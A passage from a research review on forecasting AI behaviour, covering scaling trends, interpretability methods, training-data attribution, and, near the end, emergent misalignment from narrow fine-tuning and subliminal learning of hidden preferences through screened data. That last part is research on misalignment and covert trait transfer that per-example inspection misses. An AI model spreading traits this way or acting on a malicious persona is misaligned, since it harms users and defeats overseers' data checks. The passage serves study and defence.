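where y is the score on the hard task, S₁ to S₃ are the three combinations, and the other letters are fitted constants. A curve like this can turn a faint early signal into a forecast. If ten times the compute raises a score from 5% to 20%, the left-hand side has gone up by about 1.56. Two more steps of the same size give 54% and 85%, whereas a straight line through the first two scores would give 35% and 50%.

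They tested this on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Using only weaker models, some of which scored barely above chance, they could often predict where scores would start rising sharply. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 models released since then, including one with 405 billion weights. The forecasts for the four tasks held up well. This is some of the best evidence that an apparently sudden ability can be predictable, because the formulas were fixed before the new models came out.

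But the method needs the new model's scores on the standard tests, so the model usually has to exist already. Forecasting an untrained model would mean first predicting those scores from compute, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues also used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The prediction was accurate, but each of the two agent tests had only one or two held-out models.

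*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that extends accuracy curves. The network was trained on saved copies of public models, and its input is a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. This suggests that irregular curves contain more information than the standard formulas extract. But, like the weather networks, it produces forecasts without showing why one task improves steadily and another stalls.

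### Trends across released models

Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a commercial model, so they often plot performance against release date instead. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, plots the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, the doubling time was 89 days for models released since 2024.

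Over two years, a doubling time of 207 days multiplies the time horizon by about 12, and a doubling time of 89 days multiplies it by almost 300. The January update still gave about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, so the new data did not simply replace the slower estimate with the faster one. A forecaster has to decide whether the recent models mark a lasting change of pace, and can't do so from the curve alone.

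By May 2026, METR regarded measurements of time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks, and the strongest model it had tested had a time horizon at least that long. So the trend can't be checked against later models until METR has longer tasks.

A trend over time also mixes several causes, because newer models usually have more compute, better training methods and more practice on the kinds of task that appear in tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such practice can make scores look more predictable while making it harder to separate the effect of compute from that of time. It therefore models the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute instead of the average score. This is sensible for forecasting what may soon be possible, but a typical model could score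 well below that.

Expert judgement has not been a reliable substitute for trends. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared expert expectations with recent test results and concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a substantial amount. Experts' errors so far seem to have been mostly too low, though those who expect progress to slow may still be right about later years.

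### What makes a task's scores predictable

Noisy loss in small models is a useful warning that a larger model's accuracy will be hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each test varied across the last ten saved copies of the largest of their small models. Across ten tests, this variation correlated at about 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7-billion-weight model. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, had the least variation and was also one of the easiest tests to predict.

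Some of the noise comes from tests having too few questions, as with the AIME problems. One of the tests that Bhagia and colleagues found hard to predict has only 500 questions, so luck alone can move a score by a couple of points. Nobody can forecast a score more accurately than the test can measure it, so adding questions may improve predictions more than a better formula would.

Predictability also depends on the answer format. The successful forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues all used a format in which the program compares the model's loss on the full text of each answer. Small models already do better than chance in this format, so there is a trend to extrapolate. When models have to answer the same questions with a letter such as A or B, they stay near chance until they have several billion weights, so the small models' scores provide almost no information about how a large model will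 do.

Scores are therefore easiest to predict when the test has many questions, its answers are short or earn partial credit, small models already do better than chance, and the training text stays similar. A forecaster can easily check all of this before the large run starts. Checking sensitivity to the random seed takes more work, because it requires training several small models that differ only in their seed. If their scores fall into two clusters, the forecast should give a probability of success and a likely score for a successful run, since the average of the two clusters may be a score that no model would get.

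## Does knowing a model's internal mechanism predict what it does on new inputs?

Knowing part of a model's mechanism can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, at least when the task is narrow. In one set of experiments, when the format or language of the questions changed, checking whether a model still used a known mechanism was usually better at detecting wrong answers than checking its confidence. In other experiments, simpler measures did as well or better. Most of the evidence comes from small models, or from tasks whose structure researchers already understood.

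### How to test an explanation

An explanation of a model has to fit the examples that suggested it, but a plain list of those examples fits them perfectly too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore separate two virtues:

accuracy = P(results already known | explanation)

fruitfulness = P(results not yet known | explanation)

The vertical bar means "given". The list has perfect accuracy, but it is no better than guessing about anything new.

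Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers nearly always test their explanations of a model with new interventions rather than new inputs. They explain what some part of the model does, then ablate or patch that part and check that the output changes as expected. Someone who relies on a model also needs to know what it will do on new inputs. Interventions on the inputs already tested may be a poor guide to that, because a model can depend on different components for different inputs.

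Several explanations of a model can fit the same known results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which appeared valid. The obvious way to choose between them is to look for an input or intervention for which they predict different results, and then try it.

### Circuits, features and attribution graphs

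The circuit for the Mary and John sentence consists of attention heads with fairly clear roles. Single neurons are harder to describe, because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which makes features overlap.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

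Here b is a constant. Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is a number, never negative, for how active that feature is. There are usually many more features than activations. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "Texas".

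By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, but a named feature is less reliable than it seems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the known faults of sparse autoencoders in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field. Some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some split into narrower ones. Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed can also produce different features.

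An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from these features. They then run the prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. With attention fixed, the contributions to each feature add together, so researchers can draw them as arrows between features. Extra nodes stand for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. Because attention is fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended where it did.

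In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups promote "Austin". The graph also contains a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step account, the team replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

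This successful prediction was about an intervention on a prompt the team had already studied. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases they captured only a small part of the mechanism.

A better test is to use a known mechanism to predict which new inputs should disrupt it. Li and colleagues cite an example by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied how a model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Some attention heads attend to the previous line break, which helps the model track the line's length. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these heads also attended to certain other characters. When they inserted those characters into ordinary text, the model became worse at predicting line breaks. They compare this effect to a visual illusion.

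### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, specifies which activations represent each variable, and tests whether changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and the researcher thinks that a certain group of activations holds S. The test, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a definite prediction attached:

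1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, the base input. It answers 6, and S should be 3.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 + 9, the source input, and record the activations that are supposed to hold S, which should be 9.
3. Run the base input again with those activations in place of its own.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

If the activations held y + z instead, the answer would be 1 + 14 = 15. If they held the final total, it would be 18, and if the network didn't use them at all, the answer would still be 6. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer.

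A variable rarely occupies a tidy set of neurons, so researchers often search for it. Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace, which is a set of directions in the activations, and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them:

new activations = (I − QᵀQ) · base + QᵀQ · source

The rows of Q are the chosen directions, and multiplying a list of activations by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along them. The search adjusts Q by gradient descent until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. Accuracy should then be measured on pairs the search did not use, because accuracy on the pairs it did use would only show that the fitting had worked.

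### Spotting wrong answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a mechanism found on ordinary questions could show when a model's answers to unusual ones were wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, on five tasks. One task was to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. In the algorithm for this task, the two intermediate variables are whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

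Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. For a new question, it records the activations that should hold one of the variables and inserts them into the runs on k of those ordinary questions. The score is

(number of runs that give the answer predicted by the algorithm) / k

If the activations still work as the variable should, most of the runs will give the predicted answer. A low score suggests the model has stopped using the mechanism that worked before, so its answer to the new question is more likely to be wrong. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers.

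Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. They also compared it with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether the answer will be right. They scored each method by its chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the table, the score before each arrow is for ordinary questions and the score after it is for altered ones. Where a method had several versions, the table gives the best.

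| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Mary and John, names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| MMLU exam questions, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

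On ordinary questions, the probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of these four tasks. It did much worse when the questions changed, presumably because it had learned patterns that accompanied correct answers without helping to produce them. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered sets, but its advantage was large only where researchers knew the mechanism well. On the exam questions, the only mechanism it could use was the shared multiple-choice format, and it beat confidence by 0.04. On the reworded instructions, its lead was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

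Representations with higher interchange accuracy were generally better at predicting errors, but some early-layer activations strongly affected the output and did little to predict errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right.

The method checks an answer after the model has run rather than forecasting it beforehand. Checking also takes more computation than answering, because each check needs k extra runs. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in the price task the model was still right 91% of the time after the currency format changed. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. Out of 100 answers in that task, it would flag about 7 of the 9 wrong ones and 18 of the 91 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of the answers it flagged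 would be correct.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li and colleagues tried to predict how whole models would behave on new inputs, using only what happened inside them on inputs like those in training. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, every string labelled "true" was properly nested, like (()()), and every string labelled "false" had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get everything right by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. The new strings, such as )((), had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested. A model that counts would call them true, while one that checks nesting would call them false.

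All the models classified at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly, but they differed widely in how they classified the new ones. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened so far from all other positions. In `)(()`, this happens only at the first bracket. They called a head hierarchical if it made this distinction on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

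Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Only 68% of the models that behaved this way had such a head, so its absence predicted behaviour less reliably than its presence. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

A fair baseline predicts the rule from the training settings, without looking inside the models. Li and colleagues fitted each method on some models and tested it on others, where guessing again scores 0.5.

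| Basis of the prediction | Random set of models held out | Training setting not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models came from familiar settings, depth and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) predicted the rule better than any internal measure did. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, those settings were almost useless, but the internal measures still predicted the rule. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, whose method also had its largest advantage after conditions changed.

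The predictions in the second row use figures such as the largest attention weight and the average position attended to, with no reference to nesting. A standard algorithm used these figures to make slightly better predictions than those based on the hierarchical heads. This weakens the case that understanding the mechanism itself improves the forecast. The advantage of the head rule is that a person can see why it should work.

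Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They removed the heads' attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of hierarchical head then followed the nesting rule less often, but models with another type followed it more often. So a head can be a sign that a model has learned a rule even when the head's attention pattern works against the rule.

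That surprising result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by behaviour on the familiar strings, as the forecast does, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that a predictor need not be a cause. In 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions, a certain kind of head predicted which grammatical rule the model would apply to new sentences, with a score of 0.76. Removing those heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

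The bracket experiment also shows the risk of testing a mechanism only on familiar inputs. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on the familiar strings by an average of 0.6% but had substantial effects on the new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Backup components, like those behind self-repair, might hide the damage on familiar strings and then fail on new ones. Eighteen of the one-layer models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the "false" ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and suppressed on familiar data.

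These results can be reconciled with the finding that causal features are the most reliable predictors, because the two groups predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model's answer to one question is right, and a feature that the model doesn't use has little to do with that. Li and colleagues predict which rule a model has learned, and they can compare that model with hundreds of similar ones whose behaviour they know. A developer with a single large model can't make that comparison.

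### Can any network match any algorithm?

Causal abstraction has a serious loophole. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the researcher can use an arbitrarily complicated map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations.

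If every input leaves a distinct trace in the network, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from that trace, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and write the result back in a form that produces the right output. The map then performs the computation credited to the network. In the same way, any book is a coded version of *Hamlet* if the codebook can be as long as the play. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite computation under some description.

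The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues found maps that gave 100% interchange accuracy on the Mary and John task for language models with random weights, which can't do anything useful. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. So a perfect score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned an algorithm.

An unrestricted map can find a mechanism that isn't there. Distributed alignment search avoids this by allowing only linear maps, but that assumes models store information along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, so a linear map can miss a mechanism that is there.

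One response is to penalise complicated maps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging an explanation E partly by

log accuracy(E) − complexity(E)

and preferring one that no small change would improve. A map with a long codebook would lose more for its complexity than it gained in accuracy. The Pythia results offer some support for this, because the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. However, Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth.

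Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network is a useful control. If the untrained network matches the algorithm equally well, the match is no evidence of what the trained network has learned. This control catches the worst cases, but a map that fails on the untrained network might still perform part of the algorithm's computation itself when fitted to the trained one.

Another response is to ask what the match lets someone predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), argue that questions about which computation a system carries out are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. On this view, Huang and colleagues provide the right kind of evidence, because they fitted their linear maps on ordinary questions and then used them to predict errors on altered ones. A map that had only memorised its fitting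 data would be unlikely to predict those errors, though predicting them doesn't prove that the proposed algorithm is the only correct description.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many findings fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They sort causal questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use models' refusal of requests as an example.

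| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether this layer produces refusal |
| Does changing them change refusal? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new jailbreaks |
| Would a change have stopped this jailbreak? | It would have stopped this one | Whether it would stop others |

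Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before. A description of a feature usually rests on first-level evidence, since it predicts when the feature will be active, but people often read it as an account of what the feature does. Joshi and colleagues note that automatically written descriptions can score well even for random structure. A circuit found by ablation rests on second-level evidence, which is enough to show that the circuit has an effect but not that it is unique.

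Joshi and colleagues say that claims of the third kind are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about one particular change to the activations, because an experimenter can replay the run with that change. Claims about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", are harder to test. Someone has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and several may fit the evidence equally well.

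Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly what quantity a method measures, which interventions the claim covers, and which other explanations the evidence cannot rule out. This would make a failed prediction more informative, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. As the table shows, none of the three levels guarantees anything about new prompts without further assumptions.

### Complete or partial understanding

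Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Particle News' *NeurIPS 2025 ends with record attendance* reports that Google's interpretability team said at the conference it was turning to practical methods with measurable impact, while OpenAI's interpretability lead favoured deeper reverse engineering to understand networks fully.

The best evidence for complete reverse engineering comes from very small models. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 is 7. The network turns each number into positions on several circles and combines them with identities such as

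cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer. Each w corresponds to a different circle, and adding the scores from several circles raises the correct answer's total further above the others. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The mechanism grew steadily while accuracy on new sums stayed low, and then accuracy rose suddenly. A forecaster with these measurements could have predicted the jump, but the team could only design the measurements after analysing a network that had finished training.

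People who favour complete understanding can also point out that a partial account may omit the component that matters on an unusual input. The leftover first-bracket rule, for example, had no visible effect on familiar strings, so a study limited to components that mattered on those strings would have missed it.

The case for partial understanding is that it already helps with larger models, and more elaborate methods often don't help more. Huang and colleagues got a small improvement on MMLU from knowing how the model handles the multiple-choice format. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Also in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two types of probe on more than 100 datasets, including cases with scarce or shifted data, and found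 no consistent advantage for the autoencoder features. Both teams tested whether the features helped with a practical task, and the features could still be useful for discovering something nobody thought to look for.

Detecting when a model will fail to generalise may not require even an ordinary probe. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting such failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability. It points to neighbourhood invariance, which measures how stable a model's responses are when someone alters the input in ways that shouldn't matter. Using this measure requires choosing sensible alterations but not knowing the mechanism, and it has worked on shifted data where other measures failed.

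*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that is now testing this question on stronger models. Entrants predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes, for example when a triangle's sides have different lengths. Mathematicians have written each solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate any number of variants and calculate the right answers. Entrants may use anything from the model's weights and activations to its output token probabilities. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases.

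In a trial on one model with 8 billion weights, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a method based on its confidence while reasoning 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the order could easily change. The organisers of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge also leave out cases where a model's success is inconsistent, which should make the task easier than judging robustness in ordinary use. The challenge's website lists a deadline of 25 October 2026 for entries and a workshop on 11 December, so it is too early to know whether detailed accounts of a model's mechanism will predict better than its confidence does.

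Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They warn that methods for understanding models have lagged behind what the models can do, and that the gap could widen. The strongest result so far, from Huang and colleagues, used mechanisms that other researchers had already put considerable effort into finding, in a model far smaller than today's best.

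## Can the effect of training data on behaviour be predicted?

Researchers can predict quite accurately how a small network's errors would change if they removed a random 1% of its training examples. It is much harder to predict which new behaviours a dataset will produce in a model that hasn't trained on it. The best forecasts of that kind in 2026 did much better than chance but were often wrong.

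### Removing one example

The basic question is what the model would have done if certain examples had been missing from its training data, or if others had been included. Retraining the model on the changed data gives the answer, but it takes a lot of computing time. If a dataset has 50,000 images and a training run takes five minutes, retraining without each image in turn would take about 174 days, and doing the same for every pair of images would require 1.25 billion runs.

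The influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Suppose training finds the weights θ with the lowest total loss, and write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i. At the lowest point the gradients sum to zero. If we now reduce the contribution of example j by a fraction t, the new lowest point satisfies

Σᵢ gᵢ(θ) − t · gⱼ(θ) = 0

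As t increases, θ has to move to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

dθ/dt = H⁻¹gⱼ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a test question,

effect of removing j ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹gⱼ

The formula is approximate because the derivative is exact only for removing a tiny fraction of the example, and it extrapolates linearly from there to t = 1. Training a deep network rarely ends at a single lowest point, so the formula no longer gives the exact derivative. For these networks, H is also far too large to invert, so researchers must approximate it.

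### Removing a group

The influence estimate for a group of training examples is the sum of the estimates for its members. The true effects may not add up this way, even in a model that only learns an average. Suppose the training data are 75 zeros and 25 fours, so the model predicts 1. Removing one four lowers the prediction by 0.0303, and the influence function estimates 0.0300. Removing all 25 lowers the prediction by 1, but the influence function estimates only 0.75. Adding up the exact single effects gives 0.76, so measuring each one more accurately would barely help. Each removal leaves a smaller dataset, so each remaining four makes up a larger share of it and has a larger effect when removed.

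In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing groups of training examples, using five real datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Many groups were made up of similar examples, so that removing them would change the model substantially. The estimates were often much too small, but they ranked the groups well, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. An analyst could therefore use them to find the most important source of data, but not to predict how much accuracy would fall without it.

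These models were an easy case because they were logistic regressions, which have a single best setting of the weights. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples showing that the close correlation does not always hold. They warn that a cluster of similar examples could matter a lot even if removing any one of them changed almost nothing, much like the attention heads that back each other up.

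### Fitting the effects to retrained models

*Datamodels* (2022) estimated the effects from retraining results instead of derivatives. The method trains many networks on random subsets of a dataset and records each network's output on one test image. It then fits

predicted output = b + Σ τᵢ

where the sum covers the examples in the subset, and τᵢ is the fitted effect of including example i. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, these predictions almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 networks trained on the same new subset.

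A linear formula can work here because it is linear only in which examples are present, so the network can still respond to the pixels in a highly nonlinear way. Random subsets also have very similar compositions. If a class has 5,000 photographs, nearly every random half of the dataset will include between 2,400 and 2,600 of them, and most curves are almost straight over such a narrow range. Averaging over 100 networks removes most of the variation from random seeds.

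Such a formula can still fail when someone deliberately removes a whole group of examples, as can the linear surrogates of component effects. If the group is ten near-identical photographs, a random half of the data omits all of them only about once in 1,000 draws, so the formula is fitted to very few such cases.

### Differentiating through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, returned to the influence function but calculated the derivative exactly. Their method treats training as a chain of steps, each of which turns the current state s(t) into the next, and applies the chain rule:

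df/dw = Σₜ (∂f/∂s(t+1)) · (∂s(t+1)/∂w)

Here w is the list of importance weights on the training examples, and the second factor counts only the direct effect of w on that step. The calculation starts with the finished model and works backwards through the training run, adding each step's contribution. It saves a few intermediate states and recomputes the others, because storing them all would take too much memory.

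The method predicts how one particular model would have turned out, with the starting weights and the order of the data held fixed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that conventional methods predict what a freshly initialised model would do on average, and that some of the variation between such models doesn't come from the data. Fixing the seed removes that variation, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

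To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared predicted and actual losses on test examples. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma-2B test covered only fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset). Accuracy declined as the share of removed data rose to 20%, because the method treats the effect of removing data as linear.

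Each test example needs its own backward calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Predicting the loss on 1,000 test examples would therefore take as much computation as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the effects of training data on many test examples together.

The method also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to the data roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but the calculation then can't account for data the model saw earlier. Kwok and colleagues found that the early steps are the most sensitive to small perturbations, which may be why this remedy works.

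### Emergent misalignment

With all these methods, someone has to choose what to measure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an effect nobody had been looking for. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect is called emergent misalignment, and the work was published in *Nature* in 2026. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

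The size of the effect depends on details that seem unrelated to harm, such as the format of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original test of eight open-ended questions to measure how often models gave answers that were both misaligned and coherent. A model with 32 billion weights did so 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. In other experiments, rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

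A comparison with harmless data is also essential. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, measured how often a 14-billion-weight model gave unsafe responses to prompts designed to provoke them. The rate rose from 40.75% before fine-tuning to 45.40% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code instead raised it to 47.85%, so the security flaws can't explain the increase in that test.

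The effect can also appear or disappear depending on how researchers measure it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent reversal was largely due to differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, and that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour.

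One explanation is that the training data teach the model to act like a malicious persona. Several teams found directions in models' activations that appear to represent such a persona, and one reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues found this for datasets in similar formats, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%.

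Li and colleagues instead explain the effect as ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts similar to the training data. They recorded the original model's activations for each prompt and measured their distance from the average activations for the training data. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

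The figure of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works on single prompts. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each setting, although many other layers gave similar results. The distance also stopped working when they added random tokens to the end of a prompt. A direction fitted to harmfulness scores did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but those scores came from the fine-tuned model, so the direction couldn't have been used to predict behaviour before training.

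Their case against the persona explanation is weaker. When they prompted models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. This shows that fine-tuning and prompting have different effects, but a fine-tuned model could still have learned a persona that appears more readily on some prompts than others.

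### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a preference from data that never mention it. In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same original model on those numbers, and the student preferred owls too. They called this subliminal learning.

Wang and colleagues measured several such shifts using training text that people and language models had screened for any reference to the target. The share of answers giving the panda as the model's favourite animal rose from 13.4% before training to 30.0% afterwards, and the share giving Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%.

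Researchers first looked for the signal in particular tokens. Some proposed that raising the probability of a certain number also raises the probability of a certain animal, because the model's internal representations of the two overlap. But the effect persisted when another team trained only on numbers without such links. That team traced the effect to the few positions where teacher models with different preferences would write different tokens.

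Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the student picks up the signal. They averaged the model's activations with the instruction to love an animal, did the same with a neutral instruction, and subtracted:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding v to the original model's activations produced the preference without any instruction. Training on the teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v. When Blank and colleagues restored the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values, the student lost more than half of the preference it had acquired.

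Each training example pushes the student only slightly in this direction, but these pushes are consistent, so their total grows faster than that of the random pushes. In a simple model where the consistent push is a hundredth the size of the random one, the two totals are equal after 10,000 examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, which fits this estimate. Because each example has such a small effect, an inspector who reads the examples one at a time is unlikely to notice anything.

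The explanation can be used to forecast which preferences a student will learn. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how often the original model named the animal when v was added with how often a trained student named it. The correlation was 0.75 in one model. For four animals, adding v had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. Peacocks were an exception, because adding v easily produced the preference but the student didn't learn it in two passes through the data. The student did learn it after ten, so the forecast was right that the trait could transfer but didn't predict how much training it would take.

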